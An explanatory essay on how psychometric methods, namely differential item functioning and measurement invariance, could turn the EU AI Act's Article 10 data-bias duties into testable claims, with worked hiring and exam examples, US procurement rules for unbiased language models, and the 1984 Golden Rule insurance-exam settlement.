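# Testing legal requirements for unbiased data and AI models with differential item functioning and measurement invariance

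## What the law asks of data, and what psychometrics can test

Psychometrics is the science of measuring people's abilities, attitudes and states of mind with tests and questionnaires. One persistent problem is that a question can mean different things to different people. An arithmetic test written in long English sentences partly tests English, so a pupil who learned the language last year may get a sum wrong that they could do in their head.

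Psychometricians have two families of methods for detecting this kind of bias. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis tests whether people from different groups who are equally good at what the test is meant to measure are equally likely to give a particular answer to a question. Measurement invariance analysis tests whether the relationship between people's ability and their scores is the same in every group, often for a whole set of questions at once.

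Makers of AI systems have the same problem with their data. A system that sorts job applicants or exam candidates learns from records of earlier people, with labels such as "suitable" or "passed". Someone inferred suitability from a test, a manager's rating or a pay rise rather than observing it directly. If that inference is less accurate for one group than for another, the system learns the errors too.

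Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of certain systems to examine their data for bias, but it sets no numerical threshold and names no test, so developers cannot tell from it what result would count as a breach. Psychometric methods can fill part of that gap by testing whether a label means the same thing in both groups. They are of little help with other parts of the duty, such as judging whether a sample covers the right regions or whether society should accept a real difference between groups.

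### The wording of Article 10

The AI Act's data requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. In *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas divides these into stand-alone systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and systems embedded in products covered by EU safety law. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, contains five passages relevant to measurement.

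| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 10(2)(d) | Providers formulate their assumptions, in particular about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent" |
| 10(2)(f) | Providers examine the data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs |
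| 10(2)(g) | Providers take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases they identify |
| 10(3) | Data sets are "relevant" and "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged against the system's intended purpose; they have "appropriate statistical properties", where applicable also for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used |
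| 10(4) | Data sets take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose requires |

Point (2)(d) has drawn less comment than the words about bias and representativeness, but the other requirements depend on it. Nobody can say whether a label is wrong until the provider has stated what it is meant to measure. The same statement is needed to identify bias, because Article 10 lists the harms that make a bias legally relevant but does not define bias itself.

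The duty falls on the provider. According to an annotated edition of *Article 10*, the Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Employers, schools and other organisations that only use such a system can also introduce bias, but Article 4a, a new provision, permits rather than requires them to process sensitive personal data to find and correct it. If a system was built without training a model on data, Article 10 applies only to the testing data, which is used to check performance independently before release.

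As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays with technical standards and national authorities. The regulation also rewrote paragraphs 1 and 6 of Article 10 and deleted paragraph 5, but it left the five passages in the table as they were adopted in 2024.

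Two exceptions reduce the number of providers who will have to comply on those dates. The first exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly afterwards, and a single unit lawfully sold before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. This exemption is only temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. The second exception concerns systems embedded in products. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit the data duties in those cases.

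### One data set and two auditors

Suppose a vocational college wants a system that recommends applicants for an electricians' course. It has the records of 10,000 past applicants, each of whom it labelled "ready" or "not ready" based on a 20-question entrance test in mathematics. Of these applicants, 2,000 (one in five) read the test in a second language, the same share as among current applicants. The college labelled 60% of the first-language readers "ready" and 42% of the second-language readers. Clerks have rescored every paper and found no mistakes.

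One auditor approves the data. In this auditor's view, the sample is representative because it mirrors the applicants, and the labels are free of errors because they match the papers. The auditor also accepts the 18-point gap, because many of the second-language readers had interrupted schooling and a sound mathematics test would show a gap of that kind. The auditor concludes that the college has examined the data for bias and found a real difference in preparation.

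Another auditor fails it because 12 of the 20 questions are word problems, some with long, idiomatic sentences. The college wrote in its file that the label measures mathematical skill, but for second-language readers it also measures reading. Some people labelled "not ready" can do the mathematics, so their labels are wrong even if the clerks added up the marks correctly. A system trained on these labels could disadvantage applicants of particular ethnic origins.

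Both auditors can cite Article 10 in good faith. The first can also argue that reading may be part of readiness for this course, because electricians read manuals and safety notices and Article 10(4) requires providers to consider the setting of use. No statistical method can settle what the label ought to measure. But if the college holds to what it wrote, that the label should measure mathematical skill, the auditors are left with one factual question that data can answer. Do second-language readers do worse on these questions than first-language readers *of the same mathematical skill*?

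### A rule about models: federal procurement in the United States

The US government has instead regulated finished language models, through its own purchasing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs agency heads to buy only those large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots) that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

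"Bias" here mostly concerns the slant of what a model writes, whereas in Article 10 it concerns effects on people's safety, their rights and how they are treated compared with others. A model could therefore satisfy one rule and break the other. The neutrality principle also depends partly on intent, and a test of outputs can detect a slant without showing whether anyone put it there on purpose.

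On 11 December 2025, the director of the White House budget office then issued guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing policies. Agencies must request at least an acceptable use policy, a summary card describing the model, system or data, resources for users, and a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles from each vendor. They may also ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations and the method behind them. Vought gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example.

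A tester might use a pair of prompts to ask a model for the case for a tax cut and then for a tax rise. If the second answer contains more hedges, the model may be slanted, or the evidence for that tax rise may be weaker, in which case the truth-seeking principle requires those hedges. The raw difference between the answers does not show which explanation is right, just as the raw gap in the college's labels does not show whether the cause is weak schooling or wordy questions. Vought's guidance sets no pass mark that would force a tester to address this problem. The order had called for this kind of latitude by instructing the budget office to "avoid over-prescription". Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

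The order and the guidance remain in force, though the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In October 2026 two large buyers put them into practice differently. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually, and that the government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". A contractor must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases the bias of a model's outputs. Applying this requirement takes a measure of bias that can show an increase, and a threshold for "materially". The law firm Wiley Rein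 reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause took effect on 19 October and that formal rulemaking will follow.

The Pentagon kept the original vocabulary. In its memo of 20 October, it called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract templates that each component can tailor to the risk of the purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

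### Constructs, items and latent variables

Psychometricians would say the college's auditors are arguing over a construct, the property that a label, question or score is meant to measure. Mathematical skill, a patient's need for care and the toxicity of an online comment are all constructs. Article 10(2)(d) can be read as an instruction to name the construct and state the assumptions that connect it to the data.

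An item is one scored unit, such as a question in the entrance test. A benchmark task for an AI model, a supervisor's rating or a single label in a data set can also be an item.

Nobody can observe a construct such as mathematical skill directly, so an analyst infers how much of it each person has from their answers to several questions. The statistical model represents the construct as a quantity called a latent variable, usually written θ (the Greek letter theta). It is useful to distinguish θ from the construct because a model can fit the answers well even when θ represents something other than what its builder intended. If all 20 questions demanded heavy reading, for example, θ would be a blend of mathematics and reading, whatever the college called it.

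### Impact and differential item functioning

Two questions on the entrance test require the same arithmetic. One is a plain calculation, "15% of 240 = ?" The other is a word problem: "A supplier who normally charges €240 for a reel of cable agrees to knock 15% off. By how much does the bill fall?" A test-taker who can do the calculation may still get stuck on the word problem if they don't know the phrase "knock off".

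The first-language readers serve as the reference group, the group for comparison. The second-language readers are the focal group, the one whose possible disadvantage is under test. Imagine that applicants come at three levels of mathematical skill, with these chances of a correct answer:

| Mathematical skill | Plain sum, both groups | Word problem, first-language readers | Word problem, second-language readers |
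|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27% | 27% | 18% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| High | 73% | 73% | 62% |

Suppose the groups also differ in schooling. Among first-language readers, 20% have a low level of schooling, 40% a middle level and 40% a high level. Among second-language readers, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%.

Overall, 54.6% of the first-language readers and 45.4% of the second-language readers answer correctly. The groups perform identically within each row of the table, so the whole gap comes from their different mix of skill levels. Psychometricians call this kind of gap impact, meaning a difference between groups in average results that reflects a real difference in the construct. Impact can result from an injustice, such as unequal access to decent schooling, but even then it is not a flaw in the question.

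On the word problem, 54.6% of first-language readers and 34.8% of second-language readers answer correctly, a gap of about 20 points. Roughly 9 of those points are the same impact as before. The other 11 or so arise within the rows, because at every level of mathematical skill, second-language readers are less likely than first-language readers to answer correctly. This is DIF, which means that people at the same level of the construct but in different groups have different chances of a given result on the item.

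The raw gap can also hide a biased question. If the two groups swapped schooling, so that the second-language readers were the better mathematicians, 45.4% of first-language readers and 43.6% of second-language readers would solve the same word problem. An auditor who looked only at averages would see a gap of under two points and approve the question, even though it lowers second-language readers' success rate by 9 to 12 points at every level of skill.

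### Measurement invariance

The psychometrician William Meredith gave the general definition in 1993. In slightly simplified notation, let X be the observed result, θ the latent variable and G the group. X is measurement invariant with respect to G if

P(X = x | θ, G = g) = P(X = x | θ)

for every possible result x, every level of θ and every group g. The vertical bar means "given". In words: once we know how much of the construct a person has, learning which group they belong to tells us nothing more about the result they are likely to get.

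The plain sum satisfies the equation, because a highly skilled applicant has a 73% chance of solving it whatever their first language. The word problem violates the equation, because an equally skilled applicant's chance is either 73% or 62%, depending on their first language. When X is a single item, DIF means that the equation fails. X can also be a total score or a whole pattern of answers, in which case the equation applies to the test rather than to one item.

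Measurement invariance does not require groups to have equal averages. It therefore differs from the everyday sense of an "unbiased" test, and it conflicts with any legal argument that treats unequal results as sufficient proof of biased data. Invariance allows analysts to interpret a gap between groups. *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?* (Borsboom, 2006) explains that the same attribute must relate to the same observations in the same way in each group. Otherwise, differences in raw scores cannot support conclusions about differences in the attribute. If only some items fail this requirement, analysts can sometimes model them separately and still compare the groups, but they have to find those items first.

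### Two models of how a person answers an item

Item response theory (IRT) specifies the form of the probabilities, which Meredith's definition leaves open. IRT models give the probability of a result based on the person's level on the construct and the item's properties.

The one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, gives each item a single property, its difficulty b:

P(correct | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

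Skill (θ) and difficulty (b) are on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The chance approaches 100% as skill rises above difficulty and zero as skill falls below it. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal θ − b.

The percentages in the table come from this formula, with θ = −1, 0 and 1 for low, middle and high skill. The plain sum has b = 0 for everyone. The word problem has b = 0 for first-language readers and b = 0.5 for second-language readers, so it has DIF of half a logit. At equal skill, a first-language reader's odds of solving it are exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times those of a second-language reader. The gap is 9, 12 and 11 percentage points at low, middle and high skill, but 0.5 logits at all three, which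 is one reason psychometricians like to state DIF in logits.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which governs how steeply the chance of success rises with skill:

P(correct | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An item with high discrimination, a, separates skilled from unskilled people sharply, while an item whose discrimination is near zero provides almost no information about skill. Groups can differ in a as well as in b. Suppose another word problem has b = 0 for both groups, but a = 1 for first-language readers and a = 0.6 for second-language readers, because their answers depend so much on whether they know the vocabulary. At high skill, first-language readers have a 73% chance of answering correctly and second-language readers 65%. At low skill, the chances are 27% and 35%, so second-language readers have the advantage. Psychometricians call this non-uniform DIF, and they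 call a constant difference in difficulty uniform DIF. An auditor who averaged over skill levels could miss non-uniform DIF entirely, even though the item ranks second-language readers less reliably.

Both models depend on skill θ and difficulty b only through the difference θ − b. If every question on the test were half a logit harder for second-language readers, their answers would therefore look the same as if the questions were fair and those readers were half a logit less skilled. To put the groups on a common scale, an analyst needs anchor items, which are items that can be assumed to work alike in all groups. The college's eight plain sums are natural candidates. If the test had consisted only of word problems, the auditors would have needed evidence from outside the test to answer their factual question.

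### DIF is a matter of degree

Different methods for detecting differential item functioning (DIF) can give different results on the same data. Five research teams each used their own method to look for DIF between English and Spanish speakers who had taken the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of cognitive functioning. Borsboom reports that all five teams agreed on 9 of the 21 items, finding that four had DIF and five did not. The teams did not all agree on the other 12.

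The four cases the teams agreed on make sense. "What state are we in?" was easier for English speakers, perhaps because the groups differed in education. Repeating "no ifs, ands, or buts" was easier for Spanish speakers, whose version, "no hay peros que valgan", is far less of a tongue-twister. Borsboom attributes the disagreement on the other items mainly to the teams' criteria. Some teams flagged an item when a significance test was positive, others when the effect size passed a cut-off, and the cut-offs differed. If that is right, agreeing on a criterion beforehand would remove much of the disagreement. It would not show that the criterion was correct, and Borsboom doubts that a correct one exists.

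DIF comes in degrees, but measurement invariance holds only if the difference between groups is exactly zero, which hardly ever happens with real data. Borsboom argues that with a large enough sample, a significance test would probably flag every item in every test for every pair of groups. AI training sets are often that large, so a finding of "statistically significant bias" in a million labels may reflect the sample size more than the amount of bias.

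Removing the flagged items does not reliably help either. In the Mini-Mental data, items that favoured English speakers and items that favoured Spanish speakers offset each other almost perfectly, so the total score was virtually unbiased. Deleting the four worst items could have made the total more biased. A provider who deleted them under Article 10(2)(g) would have a documented mitigation measure, but the deletion may well have made the label worse.

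According to Borsboom, how much DIF is acceptable depends on how the scores will be used. A researcher who studies alcohol and cognition separately within each language group can tolerate DIF that would invalidate a comparison of the groups' averages, provided the source of the DIF does not also distort the ranking within each group. Decisions about individuals call for stricter standards than research does. Article 10 similarly ties its quality criteria to a system's intended purpose, but it sets no numerical limits. Someone therefore has to set a tolerance, the largest group difference they will treat as negligible, before they see the results.

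## Writing a legal duty as a claim that data can refute

A refutable claim specifies a result that would show it to be false. A provider could write in its compliance file, "We examined our data for bias and found no serious problem." No result could contradict that sentence, because it does not state what the provider looked for or how large a problem would count as serious.

Published guidance on Article 10 of the AI Act tends to offer questions rather than claims that data can refute. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns seven articles and one annex of the Act into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions for makers of recruitment systems. Some of the questions come close to asking for a measurement. One asks whether the provider assumes that similar qualifications from different education systems are equivalent,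 and another asks how the provider accounted for human error and subjectivity in past evaluations. But a provider can answer both in prose, and the checklist does not define which answers would count as failure.

### Where bias enters the data

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms blamed on unfair algorithms begin when someone turns a construct into a measurement. One of their examples is a type of model that US health care providers use to choose patients for programmes with extra support. The construct was need for care, but many developers used the cost of care instead, because costs are on record. Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs, partly because they had different access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black.

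Even if the cost records were correct to the cent, they could have measured need badly. Checking the model's predictions against later costs would not have exposed the problem, because later costs are distorted in the same way. In psychometrics, this is a failure of measurement invariance. Employers can make the same mistake. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) points out that if a company measures "employee quality" by past salary, it builds existing pay gaps between men and women into the label.

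Jacobs and Wallach argue from well-known cases rather than a count, so their argument does not establish what share of unfairness starts this way. Some unfairness has other causes. Shrishak notes in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, that compressing a model can reduce its performance for under-represented people, however good the labels were.

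Still, measurement is a sensible place to look under Article 10. Meding (2025) observes in *It's complicated* that points (2)(f) and (2)(g) concern a system's input data, whereas most fairness metrics compare its outputs. Those metrics therefore do not apply directly, and researchers have done much less work on detecting bias in the input. DIF analysis needs only the data, so a provider can run it before any model exists.

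### Six steps from clause to claim

1. Name the construct, in words that do not refer to the label itself.
2. List the items that measure it.
3. Name the reference group, the focal group and the setting of use.
4. Choose the matching variable, the score or estimate that identifies people at the same level of the construct.
5. State what should be equal between the groups, and the tolerance.
6. Before looking at the results, write down which of them would count against the claim.

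Test developers work in a similar order. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (Graziotin, Lenberg and colleagues, 2020) lists 14 phases, starting with the purpose of the scores and the constructs behind them and reaching test bias in phase 13. AI providers often start with data that somebody else collected for another purpose, so they have to reconstruct the early phases afterwards, which makes it tempting to pick whichever construct the data happen to measure well. A dated record of steps 1 to 6 makes this easier to detect.

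### A hiring data set, step by step

Suppose a software company is building a system to recommend candidates for jobs giving customers technical support by telephone. The company has records of 12,000 past interviews in English, 9,000 with native speakers and 3,000 with non-native speakers. After each interview, a rater recorded whether the candidate met each of twelve criteria, and the system will learn to predict how many a new candidate would meet. The system would almost certainly be high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Act service desk gives a similar example, a system that scores applicants' answers on "linguistic and substantive criteria" and ranks them for interview.

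**The construct.** The company writes that the ratings measure skill in solving customers' technical problems by telephone. It also has to define "communicates clearly". *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "background concept", the loose collection of meanings people attach to a word, from a "systematized concept", an explicit definition. The background concept of clear communication might include accent, grammar, speed and the order in which someone explains things. The company defines it more narrowly, as giving instructions that a customer with no technical training could follow on first hearing. Under that definition, an accent matters only if it stops the customer from following the instructions. Support staff or a trade union can dispute the definition without knowing any statistics.

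The company could cheat at this step by writing that the label measures "the rater's opinion of the candidate". No data could then refute the claim of invariance, because candidates of whom raters have the same opinion would get the same rating by definition. But the company would have to explain why a system meant to find good support staff should learn raters' opinions, which is harder under the Act's requirement that data be relevant to the intended purpose.

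**The items.** The twelve criteria are whether the candidate:

- asks what the customer has already tried
- checks simple causes first
- identifies the likely fault
- proposes a workable fix
- explains the steps in order
- communicates clearly
- stays calm with an angry caller
- confirms that the fix worked
- knows when to pass a problem on
- protects customers' data
- keeps accurate notes
- gives a relevant example from past work

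The company will test "communicates clearly" because a rater's dislike of an accent could easily affect that rating. It could also test the other ratings one at a time.

Native English speakers are the reference group and non-native speakers the focal group, based on the first language they gave on the application form. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language. The non-native category is crude because it combines people who went to an English-speaking school from the age of five with people who began learning English at thirty. If raters mark down only the late learners, the average for the whole group will understate the effect on them, so the company should decide beforehand whether to split the group.

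The setting is telephone support in English. If the company later sells the system for text chat support, where nobody hears an accent, it will need a new claim. Wallach and colleagues point out that, in measurement generally, evidence that an instrument is valid in one context may not hold in another.

The company needs a matching variable so that it can compare native and non-native speakers who are equally good at the job. Analysts usually match people on their score on the test that contains the item because, as *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) explains, that score is often the best available measure of the ability. Here the company matches candidates on how many of the other eleven criteria they met.

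This choice has a weakness, because the same raters produced those eleven answers. If they were equally harsh on non-native speakers on all twelve criteria, comparing candidates with equal scores would not reveal the bias, just as it would not in a college entrance test made up only of word problems. The analysis can only detect whether "communicates clearly" disadvantages non-native speakers *more than the other criteria do*. To find a bias that affects all the criteria, the company needs a measure that does not come from the raters. For example, it could have candidates repair a faulty computer and have the repair graded by a marker who sees only the computer.

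Commercial test developers already make comparisons of this kind. According to *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024), Duolingo checks the automated writing and speaking scorers in its English test for differences by gender or first language after controlling for response quality. It also runs DIF analyses on the test questions and sends potentially biased ones back for review.

**The equality and the tolerance.** Let Y = 1 when the rater answers yes to "communicates clearly", and let S be the number of other criteria met, from 0 to 11. The expected equality is

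P(Y = 1 | S = s, non-native) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, native)

for every value of s. This is Meredith's definition of invariance with the observed score S standing in for the latent variable θ. Exact equality is unrealistic, so the company adds a tolerance, here five percentage points for the sake of illustration. The entry in its file reads:

> Among candidates who met the same number of the other eleven criteria, native and non-native speakers are equally likely to be rated as communicating clearly. The average gap, weighted by the number of non-native speakers at each score, is at most 5 percentage points. Within each group of low, middle and high scorers, the average gap is at most 10 percentage points.

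The separate limits guard against non-uniform DIF, which an average can hide.

The company will estimate four gaps, one overall and one for each score band, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for each. The claim fails if any interval lies entirely outside its limits. It stands if all four lie within their limits, and is otherwise undecided. With 12,000 candidates, the interval for the overall gap would extend about two points on either side of the estimate. An estimated overall gap of nine points would therefore refute the claim, but an estimate of four would leave it undecided, because the true gap could be as large as six.

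Unless this rule is fixed in advance, the company could try several groups, scores and cut-offs and report the most flattering combination. Meding describes the same practice with fairness metrics, where researchers call it "fairness hacking".

A failed claim would not prove that the raters were prejudiced, because non-native speakers might be harder to follow by telephone than native speakers who are equally good at finding faults. Under its own definition, the company can check this by playing recordings to people with no technical training and seeing whether they can carry out the instructions. If the listeners do equally well with both groups, the raters were wrong. If they do not, the criterion may have recorded a real difference in clarity, and the company has to justify how much weight clarity should have in the job.

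### Article 10, phrase by phrase

Only some of Article 10 can go through these steps. The table sorts its phrases by the kind of evidence that could settle them.

| Phrase | What could settle it | In the hiring data |
|---|---|---|
| (2)(a) "design choices" | Judgement | Why use yes-or-no criteria rather than a five-point scale? |
| (2)(b) "origin of data" | Records | Who rated the candidates, and for what purpose? |
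| (2)(c) "annotation, labelling" | Invariance test | Do raters apply each criterion alike to both groups? |
| (2)(d) what the data "are supposed to measure" | Invariance test, once the provider has named a construct | Does "communicates clearly" reflect the same skill in both groups? |
| (2)(e) "quantity and suitability" | Sample-size calculation for quantity; judgement for suitability | Are there enough non-native speakers to detect a gap of five points? |
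| (2)(f) "possible biases" | Invariance test for biased measurement; law for which harms count | Do equally skilled candidates get different ratings, and could that lead to unlawful discrimination? |
| (2)(g) "appropriate measures" | Judgement, though a repeat test can show whether a measure worked | Is it enough to retrain the raters, or must they rescore old interviews? |
| (2)(h) "data gaps"; (3) "complete" | Missing-data check | Did raters leave more blanks for one group? |
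| (3) "relevant" | Judgement | Should keeping accurate notes count towards this job? |
| (3) "sufficiently representative" | Sampling comparison; judgement for "sufficiently" | Do the 12,000 candidates resemble future applicants? |
| (3) "free of errors" | Repeat ratings for random errors; invariance test for errors that differ by group | Do two raters agree, and are they wrong more often about one group? |
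| (3) "appropriate statistical properties" | Invariance could be one such property, but the Act does not list any | Which properties matter for non-native speakers? |
| (4) the "setting" of use | Sampling comparison, or an invariance test between settings if the data cover several | Do ratings from interviews mean the same for telephone work? |

Representativeness and measurement are easy to confuse because people use the word "bias" for problems with either. In Shrishak's examples, adding women can help when a medical data set contains too few women with heart attacks, but not when a CV-screening system relies on a proxy for gender. Likewise, if the hiring company collected 6,000 more interviews with non-native speakers to make the groups equal in size, raters who penalised accents would have penalised those candidates too.

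The Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), tends towards the sampling view in its non-binding guide to Article 10. It describes bias as a possible systematic error caused by imbalanced data. Its example is a century of records on promotion to management, in which nearly all the successful candidates are men. AESIA says these data are only unbalanced, not incorrect. That is true if the data are used only as a record of who was promoted. But if a provider uses them to measure who *deserved* promotion, and managers undervalued women's work, many of the labels are wrong and rebalancing the sample will not correct them.

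AESIA also treats point (2)(d) as a matter of identifying the information a system needs, such as blood sugar and heart rate for an insulin pump. This is necessary, but the words "supposed to measure" also raise the question of whether the recorded values measure, for everyone, what the provider thinks they do.

Errors need two kinds of test because raters can share a bias. Asking a second rater to score the same interviews will expose slips and guesswork, but if both raters dislike the same accent, they will agree on scores that are wrong.

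Completeness checks have a similar weakness. AESIA suggests counting how many records contain a value for a feature and requiring 100% if the feature is essential. But a data set slightly below 100% can be harmless, and a data set can reach 100% because someone deleted every incomplete record. If raters most often left "communicates clearly" blank for non-native speakers whom they found hard to judge, deleting those records would remove the candidates who matter most to the invariance test.

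A system trained on irrelevant data can still appear to work. If raters penalise accents, accent helps to predict their ratings, and a system that uses it will look more accurate. Whether accent *should* count depends on the job, not on how well it predicts the ratings. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), which discusses the draft Act, underestimates this problem. It calls the relevance requirement mechanical and redundant, on the ground that a system trained on irrelevant data would not work anyway.

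The same is true of "appropriate". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act gives no specific guidance on what types or degree of unequal treatment are unacceptable. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), discrimination law contains no explicit formula for this either, and choosing a fairness metric comes down to deciding what should be equal. An invariance claim rests on one such decision, that equally skilled people should get equal ratings. Someone who thinks employers should compensate for unequal schooling may reasonably want something else to be equal.

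### Labels with no agreed construct

The procedure assumes that a label measures something. "Communicates clearly" does, provided the company has defined it, but many hiring data sets contain only the label "hired", and what that measures is much less obvious. Hiring depends on the number of vacancies, the budget, the other applicants and the manager's taste, as well as on ability. Without an agreed construct, nobody can compare two groups at the same level of it or write down the equation for invariance.

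Jacobs and Wallach recognise part of this problem. They call a person's "quality" essentially contested, meaning that people hold several, sometimes conflicting, ideas of what it is. They also criticise fairness research that assumes that true quality can be read accurately from the data. Some research traditions would reject any measure of such a construct until people agreed on its meaning, but Jacobs and Wallach think it more practical to require a clear statement of which meaning the measure is supposed to capture.

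A provider therefore has two options for the label "hired". It can treat the label as a record of past decisions, which makes it almost free of errors. But then there is no invariance claim to test, and the provider has to defend a system that learns to repeat those decisions on other grounds. Alternatively, it can claim that "hired" measures suitability for the job. It then needs separate evidence of suitability, such as the computer-repair exercise, for both successful and rejected candidates. Later job performance is not enough, because it exists only for the people the company hired. The provider can then test whether native and non-native speakers who did equally well in the exercise were equally likely to be hired, though the reliability of the result depends on how well the exercise measures suitability.

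The objection therefore holds when "hired" is the only item in the data, and it is a good reason for employers to keep the ratings that led to a decision. With all twelve answers on file, an analyst can look for the criterion that works differently for non-native speakers, which is impossible with only the final decision.

### How much of this mapping is established

Each part of the procedure comes from published work: the definition of invariance, the use of test scores for matching, the ordering of purpose, construct and items, and the argument that harms arise in measurement. The link to Article 10 is an inference. No published work appears to derive a DIF or invariance test from the article's wording, and no court or regulator is known to have accepted such a test as evidence of compliance. The table entries that mention an invariance test are therefore proposals.

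Other papers translate the Act's requirements into technical terms differently. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) states that compliance with Article 10 typically involves measures such as encryption, pseudonymisation and access controls. These protect the hiring company's records but don't show whether the ratings are right. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) matches the Act's phrases to engineers' dimensions of data quality, such as completeness, and finds that legal and technical readings sometimes diverge. In December 2025, AESIA listed a European standard on managing bias in AI systems as still in development. If the final version prescribes its own tests, providers will have a strong reason to run those first.

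## Comparing raw gaps or matched cases: the Golden Rule settlement

Anyone who tests for bias must first choose between a raw comparison, which includes everyone in each group, and a matched comparison, which compares only people at the same level of the construct. The company hiring telephone support staff used a matched comparison, between native and non-native speakers who had met the same number of other criteria. A simpler, raw comparison would have included all the native and non-native speakers.

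A 1984 legal settlement in Illinois made raw gaps the basis for choosing questions in a professional exam. People on both sides of the dispute then measured the effects, so the case shows what a numerical rule against bias can do in practice.

### An insurance examination in Illinois

In October 1975 Illinois introduced a new licensing examination for insurance agents, written by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the largest test publisher in the United States. The head of the Golden Rule Insurance Company recalled that only about 31% of candidates passed at first, compared with 60–70% on the previous test (Tesh, 1990, *Conceptualizations of Test Bias and Adverse Impact*). ETS changed the examination in May 1976, the overall passing rate rose above 70%, and most of the industry stopped complaining. But nobody had studied the effect on Black candidates. Golden Rule and five people who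 had failed sued ETS and the state that year, alleging that the examination was racially biased and had little to do with an insurance agent's work.

Neither ETS nor the state had recorded candidates' race, so the plaintiffs estimated passing rates from the photographs attached to licence applications. A court dismissed the suit twice before an appeal court revived it in 1980. The parties settled in November 1984. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reported that ETS paid no damages and admitted no guilt, and that the agreement was to run for seven years.

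The settlement required ETS to ask candidates for their race and publish the results. In 1985, before the new question papers were introduced, 83% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance examination. On the accident and health insurance examination, the figures were 74% and 41%.

### The thresholds

ETS kept control of the subjects in the examination and their weights. Within each subject, it had to sort its questions into two types. A Type I question met two conditions:

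- At least 40% of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answered it correctly.
- The percentages of Black and white candidates who answered it correctly differed by no more than 15 points.

All other questions were Type II. ETS had to use the Type I questions in order, starting with the smallest gap, and could use Type II questions only when Type I ran out. The direction of the gap did not affect the ranking, so a question that favoured white candidates by 5 points ranked above one that favoured Black candidates by 10.

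A question failed only if it missed one of the two thresholds by a statistically significant margin at the 5% level. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) calculate in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* that, for a question answered by 1,000 people, this lowered the 40% minimum to 36.96%. If 100 of the 1,000 were Black and 70% of all answers were correct, the 15-point limit rose to roughly 20 points. This margin grew when there were fewer candidates, so a question could qualify simply because ETS had little evidence about it.

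### Why a small gap can mislead

The vocational college's two questions show how this rule can go wrong. With the original mix of schooling, the fair plain sum has the smaller raw gap, so a test developer following the rule would choose it first. If the groups swap schooling, the gap is 9 points on the sum and less than 2 on the biased word problem, so the developer would choose the word problem first.

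Raw gaps also depend on how hard a question is. Suppose two people differ in skill by one logit, and a question works alike for everyone. If its difficulty lies halfway between their skill levels, the Rasch model gives them a 62% and a 38% chance of success, a gap of 24 points. If the question is three logits easier, their chances are 97% and 92%, a gap of only 5 points for the same difference in skill. A question that barely measures skill will also show a small gap, because skilled and unskilled people do about equally well on it. A publisher that selects for small gaps may therefore collect questions that are too easy or do not measure much.

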